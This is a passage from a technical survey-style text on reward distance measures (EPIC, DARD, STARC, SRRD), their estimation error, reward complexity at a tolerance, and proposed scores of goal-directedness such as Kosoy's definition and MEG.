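### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared more than 200 distances in random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.95. They drew random rewards, shaped or rescaled some of them, and blended them step by step to get both close and distant pairs. For each of 49,152 pairs, they computed the regret from following the best policy for one reward when the other applies, averaged over both directions. The table shows how strongly the distances correlate with that regret. The STARC distances use levelling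 with a random policy because the minimal-norm form took too much computation.

| Canonical form | L2 norm for scaling and distance | L1 norm for both | Best norms tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 |
| STARC | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

STARC clearly beats the original versions of EPIC and DARD, which use L2 norms. But better norms close much of the gap, and DARD with its best norms slightly outperforms STARC with L2. The highest correlation, 0.876, comes from a method that levels the reward without removing redistribution and ignores impossible moves when measuring the distance.

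STARC is much less sensitive than EPIC to a poor choice of norms. As long as the metric removes the scale, STARC's correlation never falls below 0.707, while one choice of norms reduces EPIC's to 0.052. The comparison favors STARC and DARD in one respect, because they use the dynamics of the environment in which the regret occurs. It doesn't test how well EPIC predicts regret in other environments.

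Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze where a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards and trained policies on each, first in the original maze and then in one with the wall moved. They computed the EPIC distances from moves made by a random policy. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from true reward | Score, original maze | Score, wall moved |
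|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Another reward was designed to fool EPIC. It matches the true reward everywhere except near a distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. With moves sampled from a random policy, which rarely visits that spot, EPIC measured a distance of only 0.017 from the true reward, but the policy trained on the designed reward scored −30.4. When the sample combined moves by a random policy and an expert, the distance rose to 0.397.

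Wulfe and colleagues found the failure they had predicted in two simulated tasks. In one, an agent has to reach a goal without hitting bouncing balls. Agents trained on a reward learned from labels did at least as well as those trained on the true reward, but the EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.69, while the DARD distance was 0.03. In the other task, which used a robot arm, EPIC ranked a reward that led to a score of 33 closer to the true reward than one that led to a score of 82. DARD ranked them correctly. Wulfe and colleagues report that DARD does poorly when all nearby moves have almost the same reward, because noise then dominates the comparison.

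### Estimation error

In large environments, all of these distances are estimates from samples. Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance between the true reward and each of four others in Reacher, another simulated robot arm. Their scale runs from 0 to 2 because they didn't halve the L2 distance.

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly shaped version | 0.90 | 0 |
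| Version with a second, less important target | 1.26 | Unknown |
| Random reward | 1.38 | Unknown |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimates are in the expected order, but an equivalent reward, which should be at distance 0, appears to be 0.90 away. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to the sum of absolute values, in which every error counts as positive. That would explain why the first estimate is too high but not why the last is too low. Independent noise in the two canonical forms may instead weaken their correlation. The estimates imply correlations of 0.60 and −0.46 instead of the exact values, 1 and −1. Such noise pulls all distances towards 1.41, the distance between uncorrelated rewards.

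On the corridor's scale, 0.90 becomes 0.45, more than the distance between R0 and "−1 for left". An estimate this noisy can be used to rank rewards by their similarity to a reference, but not to establish that two rewards are equivalent. Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC and DARD on their version of the robot arm task, and both gave a distance of 0.00 between the true reward and a shaped version of it. Both methods average the reward itself, so shaping can cancel exactly within a sample, whereas levelling needs a separate estimate of the value function for each reward.

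### When most transitions are missing

A sample may also contain only a small share of the moves that the formulas require. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 combinations of start and end, but an agent that steps only to neighbouring squares can make fewer than 400 different moves. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) show that missing moves distort EPIC's usual estimate, which divides each sum by the full number of moves even when many are missing. They started with eight states and a reward of 1 for every move, then randomly shaped this reward 1,000 times. All the resulting rewards should have the same canonical form. With complete data they did, but one entry had a standard deviation of 2.84 when a third of the moves were missing, and 7.36 when about three quarters were missing.

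Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, SRRD, uses more averages. Write m(X, Y) for the average reward on moves from states in X to states in Y. The canonical form is then

$$\begin{aligned}C(R)(s,a,s')=\;&R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m(s',S_1)-m(s,S_2)-\gamma\,m(S_3,S_4)\\&+\gamma\big[m(S_3,S_6)-m(S_2,S_6)\big]+\gamma^2\big[m(S_1,S_5)-m(S_4,S_5)\big]\end{aligned}$$

S₁ is the set of states that follow s', and S₂ is the set that follow s. S₃ contains the starting states of all sampled moves, and S₄ contains the states they lead to. S₅ contains the states that follow those in S₁, and S₆ contains the states that follow those in S₂. The first line resembles EPIC, but it uses only states that follow one another in the sample. These sets can have different average potentials, so the first line alone would leave some shaping. The other four terms cancel it.

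Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on the error that shaping can leave, assuming that moves in the natural direction are well sampled. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward, the relative error is at most M/3Z for SRRD, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The method with the lowest limit may not have the smallest error in a given case, but in tests on 20-by-20 grids, SRRD needed the least data to recognise shaped versions of the same reward.

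Another experiment used the distances to identify agents. Each reward described the behaviour of one of several agents, and a program had to identify the agent by finding the most similar rewards whose agents were known. In combat in the video game StarCraft II, with the game's own scores as rewards, the program was right 76.5% of the time with SRRD, 69.5% with DARD and 67.4% with EPIC. Across 28 combinations of task and reward type, SRRD was significantly better than EPIC in 22 and better than DARD in 24. SRRD's lead was smaller for rewards inferred from behaviour, which may differ by more than shaping.

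SRRD doesn't remove redistribution, so unlike STARC, it doesn't guarantee a distance of zero between rewards that order policies the same way. Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of these comparisons because computing a value function can take about as much work as learning a policy, and comparing rewards directly is supposed to avoid that work.

### Distant rewards behind similar behaviour

A distance between rewards lets us measure how far an inferred reward can be from the true one when the observer's assumptions are slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) do this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, using the halved minimal-norm distance used for the corridor. On that scale, two rewards at an angle of 60 degrees are 0.5 apart, and two at a right angle are 0.71 apart.

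If actions affect where the agent goes, an observer who assumes even a slightly wrong discount cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same holds if the observer has the transition probabilities slightly wrong. A wrong noise level (β or λ) does no harm, because the distance ignores scale.

Small errors in the observed policy can be even worse. In any model where the policy changes continuously with the reward, two rewards almost 1 apart can produce arbitrarily similar policies. In the corridor, a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 pushes right on square 4 50.5% of the time under 0.01 × R0 and 49.8% of the time under −0.01 × R0. An observer would need tens of thousands of choices to tell these agents apart, although their rewards are the maximum distance apart. Skalse and Abate prove that fixing the size of the reward in advance doesn't help, because shaping can account for nearly all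 of that size and leave the part that affects behaviour as small as before.

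## How can a reward distance be used in a complexity count?

A reward distance could help count complexity in three ways. It can show whether a simplified reward is still equivalent to the original, it comes with a canonical form whose length one could count, and it can define when two rewards are close enough to treat as the same. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the distances EPIC, DARD and STARC as ways to evaluate a learned reward without training a policy on it. Nobody designed them for counting complexity, and no published complexity count appears to use them.

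### Checking that a simpler reward is equivalent

In a small environment with rational rewards, a program can compute the two canonical forms exactly and check whether the STARC distance is zero.

In a large environment, the distance has to be estimated from samples, and the estimates vary in quality. Gleave and colleagues compared equivalent rewards in a task where a point moves along a line. EPIC gave distances below 0.001, but the nearest-point method gave 0.58 for one pair. The nearest-point method divides one distance by another, and gradient descent gives only upper bounds on both, so the ratio can be too high or too low. The STARC estimate of 0.90 for a shaped reward in the robot arm task was no better, and a test based on it would have rejected a correct simplification.

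A wrong simplification can still pass a strict distance threshold. Suppose pushing against the right-hand wall of the corridor earns 1 and pushing against the left-hand wall earns 0.728. An agent on square 1 should go right, which is worth 7.29, rather than stay, which is worth 7.28. If pushing against the left-hand wall earns 0.730 instead, staying is worth 7.30 and becomes optimal. The STARC distance between the two rewards is only 0.0007. An agent that optimizes the wrong one loses very little reward, but the optimal actions differ, so a small distance can't prove that two rewards are equivalent.

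Searching makes such errors more likely. A program that tries thousands of simplifications and keeps the shortest one that passes will tend to pick one whose estimated distance happens to be too low. Estimating the chosen simplification's distance again on fresh samples removes this bias.

If the original reward is slow to evaluate, Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a faster stand-in within distance ε of it and comparing candidates with the stand-in. By the triangle inequality, a candidate's distance from the original is at most ε more than its distance from the stand-in. This method can rule out poor candidates quickly, but it can't confirm that any candidate is exactly equivalent to the original.

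### Counting the length of a canonical form

A canonical form represents a whole equivalence class, so counting its bits avoids the search for the simplest member. In an ideal language, the lengths of the canonical form and the simplest member differ by at most a constant, but in the corridor code they can differ greatly. The next table gives the length in bits of several canonical forms of three rewards.

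| Form | R0 | −1 for every move left | −1 for left on square 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest equivalent reward | 14.2 | 41.3 | 14.2 |
| Smallest L2 norm | 67.2 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Levelled, random policy | 67.2 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Levelled, always right | 41.3 | 41.3 | 14.2 |
| Levelled, always left | 14.2 | 41.3 | 41.3 |

The form with the smallest L2 norm has eight non-zero entries for all three rewards, so its length doesn't show which reward is simple. Levelling with a fixed policy separates some rewards, but the result depends on the policy. For example, an agent that always goes left earns nothing under R0, so levelling with that policy doesn't change R0.

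One could level the reward with every deterministic policy and keep the shortest result. If a reward is zero for at least one move from every square, a policy that makes only those moves has a return of zero, so levelling with it leaves the reward unchanged. This search therefore finds the shortest equivalent reward if that reward has a zero on every square. The corridor has only 16 deterministic policies, but the number doubles with each extra square.

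EPIC's canonical form is also dense, but it has a simple pattern. If R0 rewards pushing right on square 4 and staying there, and all squares and actions have equal weight, the canonical form has only five distinct values in its 32 entries.

| Start and end of the move | Entries | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Starts and ends on squares 1 to 3 | 18 | −0.028 |
| Starts on squares 1 to 3, ends on square 4 | 6 | 0.084 |
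| Starts on square 4, ends elsewhere | 6 | −0.153 |
| Left on square 4, ends on square 4 | 1 | −0.041 |
| Right on square 4, ends on square 4 | 1 | 0.959 |

The EPIC form of R0 takes 261 bits when written entry by entry, compared with 18 for R0 itself. The gap is much smaller in a language of rules, where each rule may name a square, an action and a next square. In this language, R0 takes 16 bits. Its EPIC form is the sum of four rules: R0 itself, one value for starting on square 4, another for ending there, and a constant. Together these take 53 bits, plus a few to give the number of rules.

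A reward made of a few rules keeps a fairly short EPIC form because EPIC only adds averages over single moves. The STARC forms depend on returns over the whole future, which usually differ from square to square, so these forms are short only in a language that can describe how to compute those returns.

### Complexity at a tolerance

A reward with arbitrary real values has no finite description, so exact equivalence is not always a usable standard. The same problem arises for points in space, and *Bounding the Dimension of Points on a Line* (2016) defines the complexity of a point at precision r as the smallest Kolmogorov complexity of any rational point within 2^−r of it. *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* applies the same idea to lossy compression, using the length of the shortest program for any object within a given distortion of the original.

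With a reward distance d as the distortion, the complexity of R at tolerance ε is

$$K_\varepsilon(R)=\min\{K(R') : d(R,R')\le\varepsilon\}$$

If d is a STARC distance and the class contains a reward with a finite description, a tolerance of zero gives the class minimum. A higher tolerance can only lower the complexity. For "−1 for every move left", using the corridor code and half the L2 distance between standardised minimal-norm forms, the complexity falls in steps:

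| Tolerance | Shortest reward within it | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | −1 for every move left | 41.3 |
| 0.03 to 0.06 | A reward with three non-zero entries | 33.0 |
| 0.06 to 0.35 | −1 for pushing against the left-hand wall, 1 for pushing against the right-hand wall | 24.0 |
| 0.35 to 0.5 | R0 | 14.2 |
| 0.5 and above | Zero everywhere | 3.2 |

The reward with two entries comes close because, in the long run, steps between squares mostly cancel out and pushes against a wall don't. The last row is an artefact of how STARC scales rewards. It leaves the zero reward at zero and scales every other standardised reward to length 1, so half the distance between them is always 0.5. The tolerance therefore has to be below 0.5, because otherwise the zero reward would be close enough to stand in for any other, and every goal would count as being as simple as having no goal.

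A tolerance also helps with noise. Suppose an algorithm learns R0 with an error of up to 0.05 in each of the eight entries. For almost any such errors, the class minimum is 41.3 bits, because shaping can't remove the errors. But they move the reward by at most 0.08, so at a tolerance of 0.1 its complexity is again 14.2 bits. *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* suggests the same approach to cleaning up noisy data. However, the method would also remove weak preferences, because it doesn't distinguish them from errors.

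That paper also shows that the curve of complexity against tolerance can have very different shapes for different objects, differences that an average over many objects hides. Reporting the whole curve for a reward, as the table does, avoids having to justify a single ε.

Finding the shortest reward within ε still requires a search. For points in space, *Algorithmic Information Bounds for Distances and Orthogonal Projections* (2025) notes that it is often easier to cut off each coordinate after r binary digits than to work with the minimum. The equivalent for rewards is to round the standardised form. In the corridor, rounding the minimal-norm form to the nearest half reduces R0's eight entries back to one, and turns "−1 for every move left" into the reward with two entries. Rounding to the nearest quarter leaves R0 with five entries, or 49.0 bits, so the result depends heavily on the rounding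 step.

### From tolerance to regret

To interpret a tolerance of 0.1, one needs to know how much return it puts at risk. STARC's upper bound on regret provides this, but it includes a constant, U, for which Skalse and colleagues don't give a general value. One has to compute U for each environment and metric, using the method in their proof.

If two rewards are at distance d on the halved scale, corresponding entries of their standardised forms differ by at most 2d. Suppose the simpler reward ranks one policy at least as high as another. In the corridor, the first policy can then be at most 40d worse than the second under the standardised original. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst policies under the standardised original gives this loss as a share of the gap. For "−1 for every move left", the gap is 12.2 if the agent starts on a random square, so the share is at most 3.3d.

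The reward with two entries is 0.064 away from the original, which guarantees a loss of at most 21%. The actual worst loss is 9.5%, which occurs when the agent switches from going right except on square 4 to going left except on square 1. Both policies have a return of zero under the simpler reward, but −4.5 and −5.5 under the original. Replacing "−1 for every move left" with R0 is much riskier. The distance is 0.35, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, and the actual worst loss is 55%.

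The constant also depends on the original reward. It is 4.3 for R0 and 5.3 for a reward of 1 for going left on square 2. A single U that covers every reward in the corridor must therefore be at least 5.3 when computed this way. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10% for all three rewards would require a tolerance below 0.02.

### How many rewards can be told apart?

A tolerance also makes it possible to count how many different goals an environment allows. As Skalse and colleagues point out, dividing by the norm places every canonical form except zero on the surface of a sphere, in a space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. The surface has one dimension fewer, so the number of rewards needed to come within ε of every other grows roughly as 1/ε to that power. The number of bits needed to pick one from a list is therefore roughly

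$$\big(|S|(|A|-1)-1\big)\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

For the corridor at ε = 0.1, this is 3 × 3.32, or about 10 bits. As a check, the rewards within 0.1 of a given reward cover 1/591 of the sphere's surface, so the list needs at least 591 entries, or 9.2 bits.

A raw table with 32 entries of 8 bits each takes 256 bits. The three numbers that affect the ranking take 24 bits, or about 10 if they are stored only as precisely as the tolerance requires.

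*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) counts reward tables without treating equivalent ones as the same. If the distance between two tables is the largest difference in any entry, at most (3/ε)^(|S||A|) tables are needed to come within ε of every table of rewards between 0 and 1. For the corridor at ε = 0.1, this bound is 39 bits.

With a shared list of about a thousand rewards, any goal in the corridor takes about 10 bits at this tolerance. R0 takes 14.2 bits, so it is not especially simple by that standard. In a corridor of a thousand squares, R0 takes about 30 bits, while an entry in the list takes about 2,300. (In large environments, each dimension takes closer to log₂(1/2ε) bits, because the distance used here is halved.) A reward's short description is therefore remarkable only if it is much shorter than the reward's entry in the list.

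The nearest published count is by Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*. It concerns a learner that answers a series of questions and sees one correct answer after each, but never finds out whether its own answer was also correct. Dewasurendra describes each reward r by its optimality gap, which is how much an answer a to a question x falls short of the best one:

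$$g_r(x,a)=\sup_b r(x,b)-r(x,a)$$

Two rewards are close if their gaps are close for every question and answer. Adding a different constant to each question's rewards doesn't change the gaps, so rewards that differ only in this way count as one. Potential shaping reduces to adding these constants when the discount is zero and only the next reward matters.

If (A/ε)^d rewards are enough to come within ε of every reward in the class, and gaps lie between 0 and 1, the learner's total loss is at most d(log₂ A + 3) + 2, however many questions it answers. So the number of distinguishable rewards limits how much the learner loses while learning to act well. However, Dewasurendra counts the rewards in a class rather than the bits in one reward, and doesn't treat rewards that differ only in scale as equivalent.

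### How many bits must a safe reward carry?

Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on I(r*; r̂), the number of bits that a safe proxy reward r̂ must carry about the designer's true reward r*:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

Here V† is the lowest average true reward that counts as safe. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best proxy that carries no information about it. The divergence D_KL takes two biased coins' chances of landing heads and measures how much the coins differ. The chance that a capable agent can bring about the most easily achieved outcome is p.

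For example, if V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, the divergence is 2.3 bits. If each outcome also has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits.

Marklund and colleagues explain the factor 1/p with a simple case in which all outcomes are divided at random into a million groups and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy has to identify a safe outcome in nearly every group. For a coding agent, an outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and logs. They estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of them.

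The corridor's 10 bits are consistent with this result. Anyone who knows the corridor knows that the agent can reach either wall, so p is 1 and the bound in the example falls to 2.3 bits. Also, ten bits are enough to specify any ranking of policies in a known environment to within the tolerance, whereas Marklund and colleagues give a minimum for a designer who doesn't know what the agent will be able to do. The two counts are still related, because a reward chosen from a list of N can carry at most log₂ N bits. If safety requires millions of bits, a list of a thousand rewards can't contain a safe proxy for every designer.

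The bound assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes that share the same reward. They argue that the number of bits may stay just as large, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, the similar ones probably are too.

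## What does this change in a score of goal-directedness?

If a short reward is evidence of a goal, we can score goal-directedness as the number of bits needed to write down the policy minus the number needed to write down the reward. But this score depends on which of the equivalent rewards we use and on how we write down the policy.

In a corridor of 64 squares that otherwise works like the one with four, a table with one bit per square describes any policy in 64 bits. R0, which now rewards only pushing right on square 64, takes log₂ 129 + log₂ 128 + 8, or about 22 bits. The table below compares R0 with two shaped versions.

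| Reward | Non-zero entries | Bits | Score, policy as a table (64 bits) | Score, policy in a sparse code (6 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 1 | 22 | 42 | −16 |
| R0 shaped with the optimal return | 64 | 643 | −579 | −637 |
| R0 shaped with Φ(s) = s | 127 | 1,030 | −966 | −1,024 |

The agent behaves the same way whether the reward is R0 or the version with Φ(s) = s. R0 saves 42 bits and makes the agent look goal-directed, but the version with Φ(s) = s takes 966 bits more than the policy it is supposed to explain.

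Choosing the shortest equivalent reward removes this problem, but the comparison is still unfair. The code for rewards is short when most entries are zero, while the table for policies takes 64 bits even when every entry is the same. We can write policies in a sparse code too, by giving the number of squares where the agent goes left and then listing them. "Always right" has no such squares, so it takes log₂ 65 ≈ 6 bits. Even R0 is then 16 bits longer than the policy. The gap is about 10 + log₂ n bits for n squares, so it grows with the length of the corridor.

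### Why the saving disappears

The best policy in the corridor is unusually easy to describe, which might explain the result there. A harder case is a maze with 64 junctions, where the correct turn is left at 32 of them and right at the others, in no particular pattern. Sender and receiver both have the map. The sparse code now takes 67 bits for the policy, while a reward for leaving through the exit still takes 22, so sending the reward instead seems to save 45 bits.

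But the policy has a shorter description. We can start each message with one extra bit that shows whether a list of turns or a reward follows. If it's a reward, the receiver works out the best policy for that reward. The policy now takes 23 bits, one more than the reward, so the saving shrinks from 45 bits to 1.

Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, noticed this problem when she looked for a definition of goal-directedness based on behaviour alone. An optimal policy can be described as "the optimal policy for this goal and this world model". That description is only a constant longer than the descriptions of the goal and the world model combined.

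Taking the minimum complexity over equivalent rewards makes the score close to zero for every deterministic policy, so a perfect chess player and a lamp with a loose wire get nearly the same score. This is because the score is the difference between the complexity of the optimal actions and that of the shortest reward that produces them, and by the class-minimum lemma these are equal up to a constant.

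### Kosoy's definition

Kosoy's definition has to handle both this problem and the zero reward. In the 64-square corridor, the zero reward takes 7 bits, so with the policy table, the simple score for "always right" is 64 − 7 = 57. This is higher than the score of 42 with R0, although the zero reward explains nothing.

In Kosoy (2023), *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the goal is a utility function U, which gives a number to each whole history of actions and observations. A discounted sum of rewards is one example. The agent's beliefs are a Solomonoff prior, a weighted mixture of computable environments that favours those with short programs on some universal machine M. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, write the score of a policy π as

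$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\Big[\min_{\pi'}K(\pi')-K(U,M)\Big]$$

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and the minimum is over all policies π' whose expected utility is at least as high as that of π. To calculate the score, one would:

1. Choose a utility function U and a machine M, and find the expected utility of π.
2. Find the shortest program for any policy that does at least as well.
3. Subtract the bits needed to describe U and M.
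4. Repeat this for every U and M, and take the highest result (strictly, the supremum).

The second step deals with the zero reward. All policies do equally well under it, so the score uses the length of the shortest one, however complicated π is. In the maze, the simple score for the zero reward would be 67 − 7 = 60 bits. Kosoy's inner minimum replaces the agent's policy with "always right", which takes 6 bits, so the score becomes 6 − 7 = −1.

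The last step already selects the equivalent goal with the shortest description. This follows from the formula, though it isn't stated in the definition. If two utility functions rank all policies the same way under the prior, the same policies do at least as well as π under both, so the inner minimum is the same. Only their description lengths differ, and the shorter description gives the higher result. Shaping a reward therefore can't change the score, and there is no need to minimise over equivalent rewards first.

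Two utility functions give the same inner minimum whenever the same policies do at least as well as π, even if they rank other policies differently. If π is optimal, these are the optimal policies, so the score treats rewards with the same optimal actions as equivalent. If π is mediocre, they also include suboptimal policies, so rewards with the same optimal actions may not be equivalent.

### How the score can be more than a constant

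The formula alone doesn't solve the problem of short descriptions. If a program can find an optimal policy for U and M, then the inner minimum is at most K(U, M) plus a constant, and the score is at most a constant. Such a program always exists if the agent's beliefs consist of one known finite environment, such as the corridor.

With a Solomonoff prior, the optimal policy is usually uncomputable. AIXI, the ideal agent that maximises expected reward under this prior, has an infinite score because no program does as well. Programs can still have high scores. For any n, only finitely many programs have at most n bits, and each does worse than the optimal policy. A longer program can do better than all of them by storing the optimal actions for enough of the early histories, because discounting makes later actions matter less. Its score is then more than n minus the length of the goal and beliefs.

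A computable policy can't score more than its own complexity plus a constant, because it is itself one of the policies that do at least as well as it does. Kosoy therefore reads the score as roughly the number of bits in a policy that are "contributing to its agency".

The other solution is to count computation as well as program length. Kosoy's version adds the memory used and the logarithm of the running time, each with its own weight. Because of the logarithm, searching through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much as storing n bits. Chess then has a gap again, because checking for checkmate is quick but finding perfect moves is not. At one bit per doubling of running time, going through roughly 10⁴⁴ chess positions adds about 146 bits. "Always right" still scores nothing in the corridor, since a program can follow that policy without any search.

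An early reader objected that this can't work, because any policy is optimal for a reward function that gives reward only while the agent does exactly what the policy would do. That reward function consists of little more than the policy, so a shorter description of it would give an equally short description of the policy. Kosoy replied that this is true of that reward function, which is why it scores about zero. Another reward function may be much simpler than the policy, and the definition uses that one if it exists, so an agent scores near zero only if there is no such reward function.

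A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* later raised an objection that is harder to answer, which is that explicit optimisers can be very short programs. A program can approximate the ideal agent for U, with a setting n that controls how accurate the approximation is. Even an enormous n can have a short description, such as a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The program then pursues U extremely well but is only slightly longer than U, so its score seems low. Kosoy agreed, and said that the version that ignores computational resources was only a toy model. A version that included them would count the program's enormous running time.

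A high score also doesn't identify a single goal. Kosoy conjectured that if two utility functions make the same ideal policy optimal, they differ locally only by scaling and a constant. Readers found counterexamples, such as setting the utility to zero on every history that follows an action the agent never takes. Similarly, when every move right in the corridor earns 1, moving left can earn any reward below 1 without changing the optimal policy.

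### Sampling sparse rewards

Xu and Rivera avoid program lengths by asking how often a policy turns up when one samples rewards at random. They use three ways to generate a policy:

- Uniform policy sampling picks every policy with the same probability.
- Uniform reward sampling draws a reward between −1 and 1 for every move and then picks an optimal policy.
- Uniform sparsity sampling draws rewards for only some of the moves, sets the others to zero and then picks an optimal policy.

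The score is the ratio of the policy's probabilities under two of these methods, for example

$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{sparse rewards})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random policies})}$$

Sparsity stands for simplicity, because giving rewards for a few moves is simpler than giving them for all.

We can calculate the effect exactly for the four-square corridor if only one randomly chosen move has a reward, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. When several deterministic policies are optimal, we pick one at random. Sampling policies uniformly gives each of the 16 policies a probability of 1/16.

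| Policy | Probability with one rewarded move | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, or always left | 3/32 each | 1.5 |
| Right up to square 1, 2 or 3, and left after it | 5/32 each | 2.5 |
| Any of the other 11 | 1/32 each | 0.5 |

Only one positive reward, for pushing right on square 4, makes "always right" the best policy. Two positive rewards make going back and forth between squares 2 and 3 the best policy, one for crossing in each direction, so that policy has a higher score. The score therefore depends partly on how many sparse rewards favour a policy, not just on whether a short one exists.

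Shaping a reward changes its sparsity, but it doesn't change this score for optimal policies. Suppose we shape every sampled reward with Φ(s) = s. Each reward now has at least seven non-zero entries out of eight, but the optimal policies and their probabilities stay the same. So a policy can have a high score even if the agent's own reward is dense.

A dense reward made by shaping a sparse one has the same optimal policies, so density by itself can't make an agent that optimises well less goal-directed. This matters for a safety suggestion by Xu and Rivera, who speculate that a dense reward signal might produce capable AI systems that are not goal-directed. Any such effect would have to come from how the agent learns.

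In larger environments, one can't list all the rewards that make a policy optimal. Xu and Rivera therefore generate policies with two of the methods and train a classifier to predict which method produced a given policy. The score is p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's estimated probability that the policy came from the more goal-directed method. They tested this on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always choose to stay where it was. The most useful feature for distinguishing optimal policies from random ones was how often a policy stayed put, with optimal policies doing so less often.

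However, the comparison between sparse and dense rewards did not work, and Xu and Rivera concluded that their classifiers and features were insufficient for it. Only this comparison would isolate simplicity, since both kinds of policy are optimal for some reward. The successful tests therefore show that the method can detect optimisation, but not that it can detect a simple goal.

They also fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama 2, computing the training loss on one token, ten tokens or all the tokens in each text. A classifier using the models' internal activations could tell the copies apart, even on a second set of texts. But if the tokens are a random sample, the average loss per token is the same in all three cases, so all the copies learn the same task. The classifier may have detected the amount of feedback rather than a difference in goals.

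### Scoring a goal by its predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a score that doesn't count the length of the reward at all. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, measures how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\log\pi_\beta(a_t|s_t)-\log\tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

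Here π_β is the soft-optimal policy for U, and β sets how strongly it favours better actions. The score uses whichever β best predicts the agent's actions, so an agent that makes mistakes can still count as goal-directed.

The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right to look for cheese. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its MEG is 0.19 with natural logarithms. If it always does, its MEG is 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. In bits, these scores are 0.28 and 1.

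The paper proves that replacing U with aU + b leaves MEG unchanged for any nonzero a. If U doubles, for example, halving β gives the same predictions. A negative a works because β may be negative too, so an agent that does its best to avoid the cheese gets the same score as one that seeks it. As an optional fix, the paper suggests making the score negative for agents that do worse than random.

The proof covers potential shaping when the agent always starts in the same state and the potential is zero once the task is over. Shaping then only adds a constant to the total reward. In the corridor, an agent that goes right from square 1 for ten steps has a MEG of 10 bits under R0 and under both shaped versions, even though the three rewards take 14.2, 41.3 and 67.2 bits to write down.

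But a score that ignores length also can't penalise a reward that just restates the behaviour. The soft-optimal agent in the corridor with λ = 1 scores about 0.40 bits per step in the long run, both under R0 and under the reward log π. No utility function can give a higher score, because log π predicts the probabilities of the agent's choices exactly. So if the observer may choose any reward on actions, every policy gets the highest score its randomness allows.

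The paper avoids this by limiting which utility functions the observer may use, for example to functions of the state but not of the action. This excludes log π, and no state-only reward exactly fits the behaviour of the agent with λ = 1. The paper mentions penalising complex utility functions as an alternative, but one would then again have to decide which equivalent reward to count.

In the paper's experiments, an agent in a windy grid had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As the goal grew from one square to four, the optimal policy's MEG for the true reward fell, because more policies could reach the goal and reaching it was therefore weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. When the experiments used a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the agent, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal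 predicted its moves better than the true one. A goal that maximises the score can be more specific than the goal the agent has.

### When the link between reward and behaviour is unknown

Kosoy's score and the sampling scores assume that the agent pursues its reward more or less well, and MEG allows only one other possibility, that the agent works against it. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption and look for the simplest pair of planner and reward. But degenerate pairs, such as a reward of zero with a planner that ignores the reward, are among the simplest.

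They also argue that a pair most people would find reasonable is more complex than these. For example, experiments on anchoring found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of someone's preferences has to include the size of such biases in each situation. That requires judgements about what counts as a mistake, which a record of the person's behaviour doesn't contain.

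Minimising over equivalent rewards doesn't remove the problem. The degenerate pairs are already within a constant of the shortest possible description, so a shorter reward may bring a reasonable pair closer to them in length but can't make it clearly shorter. Minimising over a class removes only harmless ambiguities, such as the choice of scale, and the degenerate pairs belong to different classes because they imply different preferences for the agent.

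The same is true of reversing the reward. Each reward equivalent to R0 has a negative that is equivalent to −R0, and their descriptions are equally long if the code treats positive and negative values alike. An agent that seeks the right-hand wall and an agent that wants to avoid it but always picks the worst action therefore have equally simple rewards, both before and after minimising over equivalent rewards.

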